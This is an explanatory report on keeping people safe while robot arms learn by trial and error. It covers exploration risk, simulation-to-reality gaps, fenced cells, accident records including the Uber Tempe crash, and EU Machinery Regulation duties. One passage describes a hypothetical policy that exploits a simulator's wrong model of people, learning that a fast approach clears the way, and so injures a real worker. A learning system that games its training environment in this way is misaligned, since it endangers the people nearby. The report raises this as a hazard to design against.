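# Safety constraints for robots that learn near people: why training needs guarantees and how they shape the choice of method

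## How robots learn and why the learning itself can injure people

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data or from its own attempts instead of following motions that an engineer programmed in advance. It suits tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as picking parts out of a jumbled tray, folding cloth or walking over rough ground. Many methods require the robot to attempt a task repeatedly before it does it well, and a bad attempt can hurt people nearby. Safety constraints are conditions that engineers place on the robot's motion to prevent such injuries, both during training and afterward.

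The example used from here on is a robot arm with six motorised joints that stands at a workbench. Its task is to fetch parts from a tray and set them down in front of a person, who assembles them. The person's hands, forearms and head are within the arm's reach.

### Policy, reward, episode, exploration

The arm follows a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor measurements (camera images, joint angles) into the next action, here a target position for each of the six joints. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the actions improve.

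In reinforcement learning, those adjustments come from trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introductory course, describes the idea as rewarding or punishing behaviour to make it more or less likely in future. The reward is a number that a program or a human judge assigns to what the robot did. The arm collects rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or time-out. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number no greater than 1. Values of γ below 1 make a late success worth less than an early one.

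The total reward takes people into account only if an engineer includes them in it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of two-armed robots with a reward of 1 if the episode ended in success and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, an episode in which the workbench arm knocks the assembler's hand aside and then delivers the part gets the same 1 as a clean delivery.

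Exploration means trying actions whose outcomes the learner does not yet know, in order to learn from them. A robot arm that only repeats its best motion so far will not find a better one.

### One pass through the training loop

Wang and colleagues describe each step of their system, which makes it a good template. The following example adapts it to show one pass at the workbench.

The arm starts from its rest position with parts in the tray. The policy takes in camera images and outputs a short sequence of commands, which the arm carries out before the policy takes in new images. The robots in the study ran at 30 commands a second. This continues until the part reaches the assembler, the attempt fails or time runs out. If the attempt seems to be going wrong, a human operator can take over, and the recording of the takeover joins the other recordings in the training data. A separate computer,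 the learner, uses this data to update the network and sends a new version of the policy to the robots every 50 training steps. Then a person or a machine puts the parts back in the tray and the next episode begins.

Untested actions enter this loop at several points, most obviously through deliberate randomness at the start. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a manual page for a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, describes a common trick in which the learner ignores its policy for a fixed number of steps and draws actions uniformly at random from all valid ones. The default is 10,000 steps. At 30 commands a second, an arm would move randomly for about five and a half minutes, and "valid" here only means that the motors accept the command. An engineer can lower the number, and on a real arm presumably would.

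Randomness also continues after the opening phase. Many algorithms draw each action from a bell curve centred on the policy's preferred action. Most draws land close to the centre, but about one in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations away. A single joint receiving 30 commands a second would get such a draw roughly every nine minutes. The risk depends on how wide the curve is and on whether anything downstream clips the command.

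The robot can still take untested actions with the randomness switched off. Each update changes the network, so a new version may respond differently to a scene that the old one handled well. And even if the policy stays the same, the robot can encounter a new scene, for instance when the assembler leans over the tray to look for a dropped screw.

The training loop also brings people closer to the robot than ordinary operation would. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an operator who watches for positions where the policy often fails, then manually resets the robot and objects to those positions for more practice. This is a sensible way to speed up learning, but it brings the operator back into the workspace at the positions where the policy is weakest.

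### Three ways to teach the arm

Trial and error on the physical robot is only one route, and in practice engineers mix it with two others.

In imitation learning, a person repeatedly steers the arm through the task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The robot does not need to try random motions. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a study of robot hands with 16 controllable joint motions, treats imitation as the practical starting point, but adds that success in tasks full of contact depends on small variations in where the object lies, when the fingers close and whether the object begins to slip. A modest set of demonstrations will not cover all of these variations. Small errors also accumulate, because each one moves the arm a little further from anything in the recordings. Wang and colleagues found the imitation methods weakest on tasks lasting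 several minutes.

Reinforcement learning in simulation moves the trial and error into software. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, note that recent methods run hundreds of thousands of episodes this way, in many simulated copies at once, and that failures there do no damage. But a policy can behave differently on the physical robot than in the simulator, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes a project in which AI coding agents wrote the training code for real robots. One test was to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. All three agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real table, which the researchers attributed to friction, robot dynamics and the way objects move. A simulator for the workbench would also need a believable model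 of the assembler, which is arguably harder to build than a model of friction.

The remaining method is on-robot learning, which trains on the physical robot's own attempts. It is effective and fast. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations, human corrections and reinforcement learning on real arms. They reached near-perfect success on tasks such as precision assembly within 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and on average doubled the success rate of the methods they compared against. In the fleet study, a policy trained only by imitation averaged 0.68 on long tasks such as brewing tea. The study's method scored 0.79 without its on-robot stage and 0.91 with it, after four hours of training across 16 robots. The developers ran these evaluations themselves, but the gains are large enough to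 explain why engineers keep wanting to train on real robots.

### Hazard, risk and safety constraint

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, the law on the safety of machines sold in the EU, distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of injury or damage to health, from a risk, which combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A danger zone is the space in or around a machine where such a risk exists, and an exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside that zone.

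At the workbench, the hazards include the forearm swinging sideways and the gripper closing on a finger. These hazards are the same whether the policy has trained for a minute or a month, and learning mostly changes the probability that they cause harm. Lower speed and force reduce the severity of that harm, however bad the policy is.

A safety constraint is a condition on the robot's state or actions that must hold throughout training, whatever the reward. For example, a rule that the gripper stays at least d metres from the nearest person can be written as distance(sₜ) ≥ d, where sₜ is the state at step t, for every step of every episode including the first. Subtracting 10 points from the reward for touching someone is not equivalent, because a policy that touches people may still earn more reward overall. A learner that has no model of consequences also gets information from the penalty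 only after it has touched someone. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023), a perspective article, makes the general point that such a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

### Why a safe finished policy is not enough

The argument for protecting people during training, and not only afterwards, is short:

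1. To improve, a learner must try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict.
2. The policies that run early in training are, as a rule, the worst that will ever run.
3. A later update can correct the policy but cannot undo an injury.
4. So evidence that the finished policy is safe does not cover the people who were within reach while its predecessors ran.

Suppose training passes through K versions of the policy, version k runs for nₖ episodes with a person in reach, and each of those episodes injures the person with probability pₖ. The expected number of injuries is n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n_K p_K, but a test of the finished policy estimates only p_K. In an invented example, the first 200 of 1,000 episodes each carry a 1 in 500 risk of injury, and the remaining 800 each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000. The expected total is 0.408 injuries, of which 0.4 come from the first 200 episodes. The final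 policy would still look very safe in a test, because the test would measure only the lower risk.

The test may not even describe how the final policy behaved during training, when its actions still included randomness and a person was sitting at the bench. OpenAI's manual page recommends removing that randomness at test time and using the centre of the bell curve, which tends to improve performance.

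The premise about unpredictable effects is too strong, because much about a robot is known before training starts. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and colleagues explain that engineers usually have equations for how their robot moves, and can express conditions such as "do not hit the table" in the same terms. Their method lets the robot choose only actions that respect those conditions. In simulated air hockey it learned quickly, with violations that were small but not zero. Engineers can therefore know whether an action will hit the table even when they don't know how it will affect the task. Protecting people is harder, because the researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety over a whole motion when something outside the robot's control is also moving, as the assembler's hands are.

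Early policies are usually the worst, but not always. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a four-legged robot at Google that trained with a separate recovery policy, which took over whenever a fall looked likely. As the robot learned an efficient gait, the share of time under the recovery policy fell from 20% to almost nothing. But in the work on the vision-language-action critic, a robot's policy could deteriorate quickly, sometimes almost beyond recovery, if the robot went for a while without a success, so version 300 may be worse than version 200. If anything, this strengthens the conclusion, because engineers who relax a safeguard on schedule as training advances would be relying on an improvement that may not have happened.

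Robots seem to need to make mistakes to learn, but that does not mean they need to make every kind of mistake. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, said at the opening of a trial-and-error training centre in Beijing, "If it can't make a mistake, then it can't learn" (Global Times, *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, 2026). The workbench arm has to drop parts, miss the tray and run out of time, but it can do all of that without striking the assembler. Yang's robot learned two of its three skills without falling, and fell four times while learning the third, balancing on two legs.

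### Harm to people and damage to the robot

Those results concern falls, which are mainly a problem for the robot. "Safe learning" covers at least three concerns, which Liu, Tateo and colleagues list together: damage to the surroundings, damage to the robot and the safety of people nearby. Much of the research addresses the robot. Yang writes of states "that are not safe for the robot". *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* assesses an exploratory mistake by the robot time, resets and attention to the hardware it requires. Daneshmand and colleagues mention that a fall can injure a bystander, but they measure the number of falls in training. Their experiments involved no people and used three simulated walking robots with a recovery controller already available. In those experiments, their method reduced the number of falls by factors of 21 to about 255 compared with a standard algorithm.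 The 2023 perspective article surveys the field's main families of methods and notes that most of them do not consider interaction between humans and robots.

Protecting the robot often protects people too, since a robot that rarely falls will also rarely fall on anyone. But an arm sweeping at full speed through empty air damages nothing, so training a robot only to avoid damage won't discourage this motion, which becomes dangerous as soon as a hand is in the way. Recovery motions can also endanger people. Yang's robot learned to catch itself by thrusting its lifted legs outward, which protects the robot but could injure someone kneeling beside it. People, unlike a table edge, also move independently, and different parts of their bodies tolerate very different amounts of force. Readers should therefore check what the experimenters counted when a method is said to "learn safely". If they counted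 falls, broken grippers or joint-limit violations, the result shows how well the method protects the machine and is at best indirect evidence that it protects people.

### When training continues at the customer's site

Safety would be simpler if robots finished training before they worked near people, as many still more or less do. De Asis observes that behaviour learned from demonstrations or simulation is largely fixed afterwards. Developers are now working to change this. *SOP* (2026) presents a system for continuing to train large pretrained robot models on physical robots, with tasks such as folding cloth and restocking shelves. Wang and colleagues treat the robots' everyday work as a source of training data with no natural end point. More robots in use would provide more experience to improve a shared policy, which is then sent back to all of them. An arm at one bench may therefore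 change its behaviour because of something that happened at another.

Companies have begun to sell robots that learn on the job. The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes a start-up whose customers' own workers show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. According to the company, this cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes. The article does not discuss what protects the worker while the robot tries the task. Some of the company's robots tend 3D printers overnight, when perhaps nobody is near, but another installation combines robots and people in the same workflow to take apart old hard drives. There, the worker who teaches the robot can also be the one who uses it and is exposed to its mistakes.

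A robot can keep learning after its network's parameters are frozen. *VLRLA* (2026) adapts robot policies through a memory of previous attempts and their rewards, which the network reads as part of its input, so the robot's behaviour shifts from one attempt to the next. If a factory approves such an arm on Monday by recording its software version, the arm could behave differently by Friday under the same version number. The EU regulation addresses at least part of this problem by requiring the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when it goes on sale.

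## Deciding whether to train in simulation, behind a fence or among people

A robot cannot strike anyone who is out of its reach, however bad its policy is, so the first decision is where to train it. The workbench arm could train in a simulator, in a fenced cell with nobody inside, or at the bench itself with the assembler in the chair. Many readers will object to putting a person within reach of an arm that can't yet do its job, when simulated crashes hurt nobody and a fence is fairly cheap.

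The objection is right about the early part of training. The arm can learn to find the tray with nobody sitting beside it, and anyone who wants to put a person there should have to justify it. The objection is weaker later in training, because skill learned in a simulator does not fully transfer to a physical arm, people enter fenced cells more often than one would think, and the arm also has to learn how to behave around the assembler.

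### Simulation

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, reports that simulated training runs faster than real time and that policies trained this way have guided four-legged robots over rough terrain and beaten human champions at drone racing.

The main cost of training in simulation is building the simulator. For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) made a simulated copy of a tabletop with a 3D-printed arm driven by six servo motors. The copy required a scan of the room and models of 138 household objects, about 60 of which Hickok tuned to match physical originals. Each learned policy then trained for 36 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. The parts for the physical arm cost about $120 to $150, so the modelling may well cost more than a robot like this.

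Aljalbout and colleagues split the simulation-to-reality gap into two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and physical environments. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected total reward that policy π collects in each environment. A policy that tolerates the differences can do equally well in both, even though nobody can build a perfect simulator.

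At the workbench, simulation starts to differ from reality when the gripper touches something. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and a part can alternately stick and slip. To keep the computation fast, engineers model contact as spring-like forces at single points. They also have to supply a friction value, which is hard to measure and changes as the gripper pads wear. A policy trained in this simulation may squeeze the part too hard or let it slide out.

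Simulated sensors and motors also differ from real ones. Engineers often add random noise of a constant size to simulated sensors, but a real depth camera's noise varies with distance and surface, and the camera loses data at the edges of objects. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque instantly, while real motors lag, and messages between the computer and the arm can arrive late or not at all. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, an unmodelled delay of 50 milliseconds adds 5 centimetres of travel before it responds to an obstacle such as a person's hand.

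Safeguards can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers commonly put virtual walls around a physical robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy first encounters them on the hardware and may react badly. Running the same safeguards in both places is a relatively easy fix.

Simulated people usually follow fixed motion patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit wrong assumptions about them. Suppose the simulated assembler always pulls back when the gripper comes within 20 centimetres. The policy may then learn that a fast approach clears the way and shortens the delivery. The real assembler is looking at a screw and does not pull back, so the fast approach that was rewarded in simulation injures them.

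Unlike friction, people also change in response to the robot. After a week of faultless deliveries, the assembler may stop looking up and start reaching for parts early. Recordings made with version 10 of the policy therefore show how the assembler behaves around version 10, and those habits may have changed by version 30. More recordings would help, but they can't remove this problem, because each one shows a reaction to an earlier version of the policy.

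### How much performance is lost in transfer

The loss in performance between simulation and a real robot can be very large. In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut. They then ran the policies on a physical arm with seven joints, adding about 3 millimetres of error to the target position to imitate an imperfect camera. FORGE, an existing method they used for comparison, inserted the peg in 79 of 80 simulated attempts but only 3 of 24 real ones. Its successes fell from 80 out of 80 to 5 out of 20 with gears, and from 54 out of 80 to none out of 20 with nuts.

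The researchers' own method estimates from recent forces and movements what kind of contact the arm is making. On the peg task it did much worse than FORGE in simulation (48 of 80) but much better on the physical arm (11 of 22), so an engineer who chose by simulated score would have picked the method that did worse on the physical arm. The size of FORGE's drop should be treated with some caution, because the measurements come from researchers with a competing method, who adapted FORGE to an arm with a different control interface. With only two dozen trials, the 95% confidence interval for FORGE's success with the real peg is also wide, from 4% to 31%, though even 31% is far below the 98.75% it scored in simulation.

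Some policies perform almost as well on a real robot as in simulation. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) describes a flexible, tendon-driven robot that succeeded in 73% of simulated grasping attempts and 76% of real ones. Its developers called this result notable because performance typically falls after the move from simulation.

The best evidence for the objection comes from surgery. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes a retractor, a tool for holding tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. The robot learned this handover only in simulation, so no surgeon had to stand next to an untrained policy. It grasped the tool in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of 50 real ones.

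The same experiments also show that a simulator can hide a fault. When the researchers removed the mask that marks the instrument in the robot's visual input, success fell only to 88% in simulation but to 22% on the real robot. In *HANDFUL* (2026), grasping policies that all scored well in simulation varied widely on the physical robot, and those that used the palm as well as the fingertips lost less performance. Hickok found that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical arm, but the simulator overestimated all of them, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

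Simulation may be enough, but an engineer can only find out by running the policy on the physical robot. As part of their general recipe, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing in the real environment, adjusting the simulator and retraining. Even a project that trains only in simulation will therefore at some point run policies of unknown quality on a real arm.

All the percentages above are success rates, which are weak evidence about injuries. Rare events are also easy to miss in a small number of trials. If an arm completes 20 real trials without a dangerous motion, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per trial, because an arm with that risk would complete 20 trials safely about one time in twenty.

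### The empty fenced cell

In a fenced cell, the arm works with real parts, friction and delays, so it can learn things that it did not learn in the simulator. For the two-legged balancing task, Yang's team first trained the four-legged robot in simulation, and with the resulting policy it managed one jump. After further training on the physical robot, it kept its balance for up to four jumps.

The arm can't learn how the assembler reacts by training in an empty cell. An engineer could put a dummy hand on the bench, and the arm would learn to avoid a stationary, hand-shaped object. That would be useful, but it wouldn't prepare the arm for an assembler who reaches for a part at the wrong moment.

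The cell also runs in real time. At 30 seconds per episode and 30 seconds to reset the parts, 1,000 episodes take almost 17 hours. Hardware wears out during that time. Hickok cites a test site with many cheap arms where a camera went out of alignment and objects wore down during evaluation. Aljalbout and colleagues list dependence on people, hardware cost and the difficulty of automation among the bottlenecks in collecting real-world data.

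This dependence on people also makes the fence less effective. If someone puts the parts back by hand after each of those 1,000 episodes, the gate may open 1,000 times. People also go inside to retrieve a part that has rolled under the bench, free a jammed gripper or fix a camera that someone has knocked. A supervisor may lean in to see why the arm keeps missing the tray, or a colleague may bring visitors who may not know which parts of the cell are dangerous.

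Engineers can remove some of these visits. Yang's robot walked back to its starting position by itself after each episode, so nobody had to carry it. The workbench arm could return parts to a sloping tray that feeds them back in random positions. People would still have to come for jams and lost parts, which are probably most frequent early in training.

A fence protects people only if the arm loses power whenever someone goes in, and workers under time pressure can easily skip shutting it off. In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists pressure to resume work as a source of robot hazards. It also notes that programmers, operators and maintenance workers sometimes have to be in the robot's space with the power on. According to OSHA, the most common human error is over-familiarity, where workers who know the machine well put themselves in hazardous positions while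 programming it or looking for faults.

### Accidents during programming, testing and repair

In the same manual, OSHA states that many robot accidents "do not occur under normal operating conditions" but during assembly, installation, testing, initial programming, later refinement and maintenance. All of these activities have close counterparts in robot training.

Two of its example cases could easily happen in a training cell. In one, a robot moved unexpectedly during a programming sequence and struck a worker, who may not have known what the program would do. In the other, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot hit the worker.

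The general claim rests on studies from Sweden and Japan that are old enough for an earlier OSHA guideline, which refers readers to a 1986 robot standard, to have described them as recent. Newer figures on deaths are consistent with the claim, however. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. In 24 (59%), the record mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those records gave the type, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

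People who train robots constantly clear jams and clean cameras, and tracing faults in the robot's behaviour is a large part of their work.

A fence also does less to stop people who enter on purpose, for example to fix something. After an early US death involving a robot whose back could trap a worker against a fixed pole as it moved, CDC (1985) investigators concluded that the safety barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry.

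Robots also cause severe injuries that are not fatal. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses reports of such injuries and recommends guards that detect individual limbs, and measures against finger amputations. This matters at the workbench, because a sensor that detects a person walking up to the arm may miss one finger between the gripper and the tray.

### Training in a shared space

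At the shared bench, the arm can finally learn when to deliver parts to the assembler, how long to wait and what to do when a hand is in the way. But training there exposes a person to an unfinished policy, and usually a supervisor must also watch, ready to stop the robot. Such an arrangement failed badly in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018.

The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing and was testing on public roads. The system was not exploring by reinforcement learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

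At 9:58 p.m., the car was on its second lap of an established test route and had driven itself for about 19 minutes. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). It tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

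By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken more braking than the design permitted. The designers had also chosen not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down at her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

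The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian crossed with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and Arizona did not oversee such tests sufficiently. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

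Each of Uber's choices removed a protection that did not depend on the developmental software, until only the operator's attention was left. Training sessions at the workbench could end up the same way, because a supervisor who has watched 400 harmless episodes is in much the same position as the operator on her second lap. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but the better lesson for robot training is to keep a safeguard that works when nobody is paying attention.

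Humanoid robots provide newer and milder cases. In 2026, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal article about two mishaps that had spread online. One humanoid danced out of control at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers of humanoids said they were unaware of any of the robots seriously hurting or killing anyone. They have an interest in saying so, and being unaware of such cases doesn't establish that there were none. But the claim may well be true, because few humanoids work close to people yet. The US company Agility's robots work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), which makes a fall dangerous even if the robot never hits anyone with an arm.

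### What the accident record says about learning robots

None of this evidence measures the risk of a robot that learns. Layne found that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed motions. The Tempe car was not learning by trial and error, and the article on humanoids links neither mishap to training. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many hours people spent within reach of learning robots, which nobody seems to have counted.

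Injury records would also be slow to reveal a problem, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* notes that robot injuries have had no standard classification code and that injury databases lack detail on how the incidents happened. Layne had to search short descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and believes this missed some deaths. If a learning arm had broken someone's finger last year, the record might well not mention that the arm was learning.

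The record is much more useful on exposure. It shows that people get hurt when they step inside a robot's reach for a non-routine job, despite fences and instructions. This depends on human habits and work pressure and hardly at all on the robot's software, so it will probably happen around learning robots too. People near learning robots may be even worse off, because a maintenance worker can in principle look up what a programmed robot will do next, but not what a robot will do when its policy has just changed.

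### A rule for the workbench arm

A sensible rule is to train each part of the task in the emptiest place that can still teach it. Training should move to a place with more people only if two conditions hold:

1. The errors that remain come from something the current place lacks, such as real friction or a real person.
2. The people in the next place would escape serious injury even from the worst action the arm can physically carry out there.

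The second condition requires a guarantee from something outside the policy, such as a limit on speed and force or enough distance for the arm to stop in time. This applies however good the policy has become, because 20 or even 200 clean trials can't establish that a rare, violent motion won't occur. A test car at 45 mph fails this condition because no limit independent of the policy makes a collision at that speed tolerable. Its developers need independent braking, and even then they accept some risk to strangers. A 90 kg humanoid that may fall on someone also fails, which is a good reason for the plexiglass cage. A small arm moving slowly has a realistic chance of passing.

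Applied to the workbench, the rule gives this division:

| What the arm has to learn | Where it trains | Why a safer place is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the tray without hitting the bench | Simulator | It is enough, because engineers can measure the geometry |
| Recognising parts under the workshop's own lights | Simulator, then empty cell | Simulated cameras lack the real glare and noise |
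| Gripping worn or oily parts | Simulator, then empty cell | Contact and friction models are too crude |
| Setting a part down in front of an empty chair | Simulator, then empty cell | Delay and slipping affect the final position |
| Timing a delivery around the assembler's hands | Shared bench | Simulated people and dummies do not react as the assembler does |

Only the last row requires a person, and good design can further reduce what the arm must learn there. If the arm always sets parts down on one marked spot, it does not need to learn to pass them into a moving hand. If a sensor blocks every delivery while a hand is near the spot, the arm does not have to learn by trial and error to wait. At the shared bench, it then has to learn only when to bring the next part. It can explore this by varying the start time while the path and top speed stay fixed, so a bad guess makes the assembler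 wait a few seconds.

If the second condition fails, for example because the arm is too heavy or its stopping distance is too long for the space, the assembler should stay out of reach and collect parts from the spot once the arm has stopped. The arm would then never learn good timing from a person, but that matters little for fetching parts from a tray.

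## Checking what the law requires of a machine that is still learning

A safeguard that works regardless of what the policy does is also the simplest way to comply with European law. From 20 January 2027, a robot like the workbench arm will come under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no rules for machines that learn. Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

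The starting date seems unlikely to change. IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations* summarises an appeal by industry groups for more time. But the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that officials expected no delay to the requirements on control systems, which include the rules on learning. EU legislators amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the date.

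### Who has to comply

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which can be a firm that never sells a robot. For example, a workshop counts as a manufacturer if it buys a bare arm, adds a gripper and cameras, and trains it for its own bench. The European Union explains in the law's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for it) that such a machine has to comply before the workshop puts it into service.

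"Putting into service" means the first use of the machine for its intended purpose. An arm that practises on dummy parts in an empty cell has arguably not yet been put into service. Once it brings real parts to an assembler who builds real products, it has been put into service, even if every delivery also serves as training. A workshop would be unwise to rely on this distinction for long, because the requirements explicitly mention the learning phase and other laws also protect workers in the cell.

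### The rule on the learning phase

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. The rule that matters most for training is in section 1.2.1, on control systems. Once the manufacturer has established the limits of the machine's safety functions, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A safety function, such as stopping the arm when a hand comes close, is meant to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk.

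Every training update changes the policy network's parameters. The Regulation does not specify whether these count as "settings or rules", but a cautious engineer would assume they do. Whether an update is lawful then depends on what the new policy could make the arm do.

Suppose the arm can swing at 2 metres per second and only its policy slows it down near a hand. Any update might remove that behaviour, and nobody can show in advance that it won't, so training this arm beside a person would break the rule. Now suppose a separate controller, which the policy can't alter, limits the arm's speed and stops it near a hand. If those limits are strict enough to prevent injury, an update can make the arm clumsy but not dangerous. In effect, the Regulation lets the engineer update the policy as often as training requires, as long as nobody's safety depends on what the machine has learned.

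Two other requirements in the same section support this reading. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and an early policy makes errors all the time. The section also requires particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping or throwing a piece it holds, but the arm can't learn to grip parts without dropping some. The requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so this one covers a steel part that could land on the assembler's foot but not a foam block. This is another reason to finish grip training in the empty cell.

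### Task, space, records and correction

Section 1.2.1 adds duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. A robot arm that learns from its own attempts at the bench is a clear example.

Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The space is easier to enforce than the task. An engineer can draw a box around the tray, the marked delivery spot and the path between them, and have the controller stop the arm at the boundary. But an arm inside the box can still do something outside its task, such as using a part to shove the assembler's screwdriver out of the way. The best remedy is probably to give the policy fewer choices. If it controls only when a fixed delivery motion starts, it cannot make the arm perform a different task.

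The machine must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. At the workbench, that would cover when the system detected a hand and what it did next. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years after each upload. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups complained that manufacturers did not know what authorities expected of this five-year log.

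Finally, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The Regulation prescribes no method. At a minimum, someone should be able to stop the arm and restore an earlier policy.

A supervisor with a finger on the emergency stop is not enough to satisfy these requirements. Under the Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and expressly not a substitute for them. Its ergonomic principles also tell designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is the kind of monitoring Uber's test car in Tempe depended on. A supervisor at the workbench can add protection, but a training plan that needs the supervisor to notice the 401st episode going wrong is hard to reconcile with the Regulation.

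The same principles call for self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators. A policy that issues short sequences of commands can announce its actions only a moment ahead, perhaps by lighting up the place where the gripper will go next. With a fixed delivery path, the assembler would get much more warning.

### Foreseeing what the machine will learn

Under EU law, a manufacturer must assess hazards from a machine's intended evolution. The recitals extend this duty to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees when the product goes on sale.

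The manufacturer of the workbench arm might write that the arm will learn new delivery times and part shapes, handling parts of up to 500 grams and moving below a fixed speed. The assessment can then use the worst case within those bounds, so nobody has to predict each version of the policy. A wider description would give customers more freedom, but the manufacturer would have to make a larger range of behaviour safe.

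Suppose a customer later trains the arm to hand over knives, a use the manufacturer never planned. This creates a new hazard. If the hazard requires a new guard, and fitting that guard means altering the existing safety control system, the customer has made what the European Union defines as a substantial modification. Anyone who makes such a modification must have the machine's conformity assessed again. The definition is fairly narrow because it excludes changes that increase the risk without requiring new protective measures of this sort.

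The rule on substantial modification also fits learning machines awkwardly. The duty falls on the person who carries out the modification, but if the arm's own training leads it to behave in an unforeseen way, no person chose the change. Official guidance may eventually deal with this. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting that guidance, reported slow progress on substantial modification in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

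### When an outside body must assess the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer can check conformity itself and declare the result. Annex I lists exceptions in two parts. According to the European Commission, Part A products must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. For Part B products, the manufacturer can still declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose.

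The European Parliament counts six categories in Part A. Most are familiar equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. Two concern learning robots. One covers safety components and the other covers systems built into machines, in both cases only those that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system, not the rest of the machine.

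A robot therefore does not need outside assessment merely because it learns. The result depends on whether machine learning does the protecting:

| Design at the workbench | Does machine learning ensure a safety function? | Is outside assessment compulsory under Part A? |
|---|---|---|
| A learned policy fetches parts, and a conventional sensor and controller stop the arm near a hand | No | No |
| A built-in neural network detects hands and stops the arm, and it keeps learning at the bench | Yes | Yes, for the detection system |
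| The same network, frozen before sale | Yes | Disputed |
| The policy has learned to avoid hands and keeps learning, and nothing else protects the assembler | Yes, if the manufacturer relies on it | Yes |

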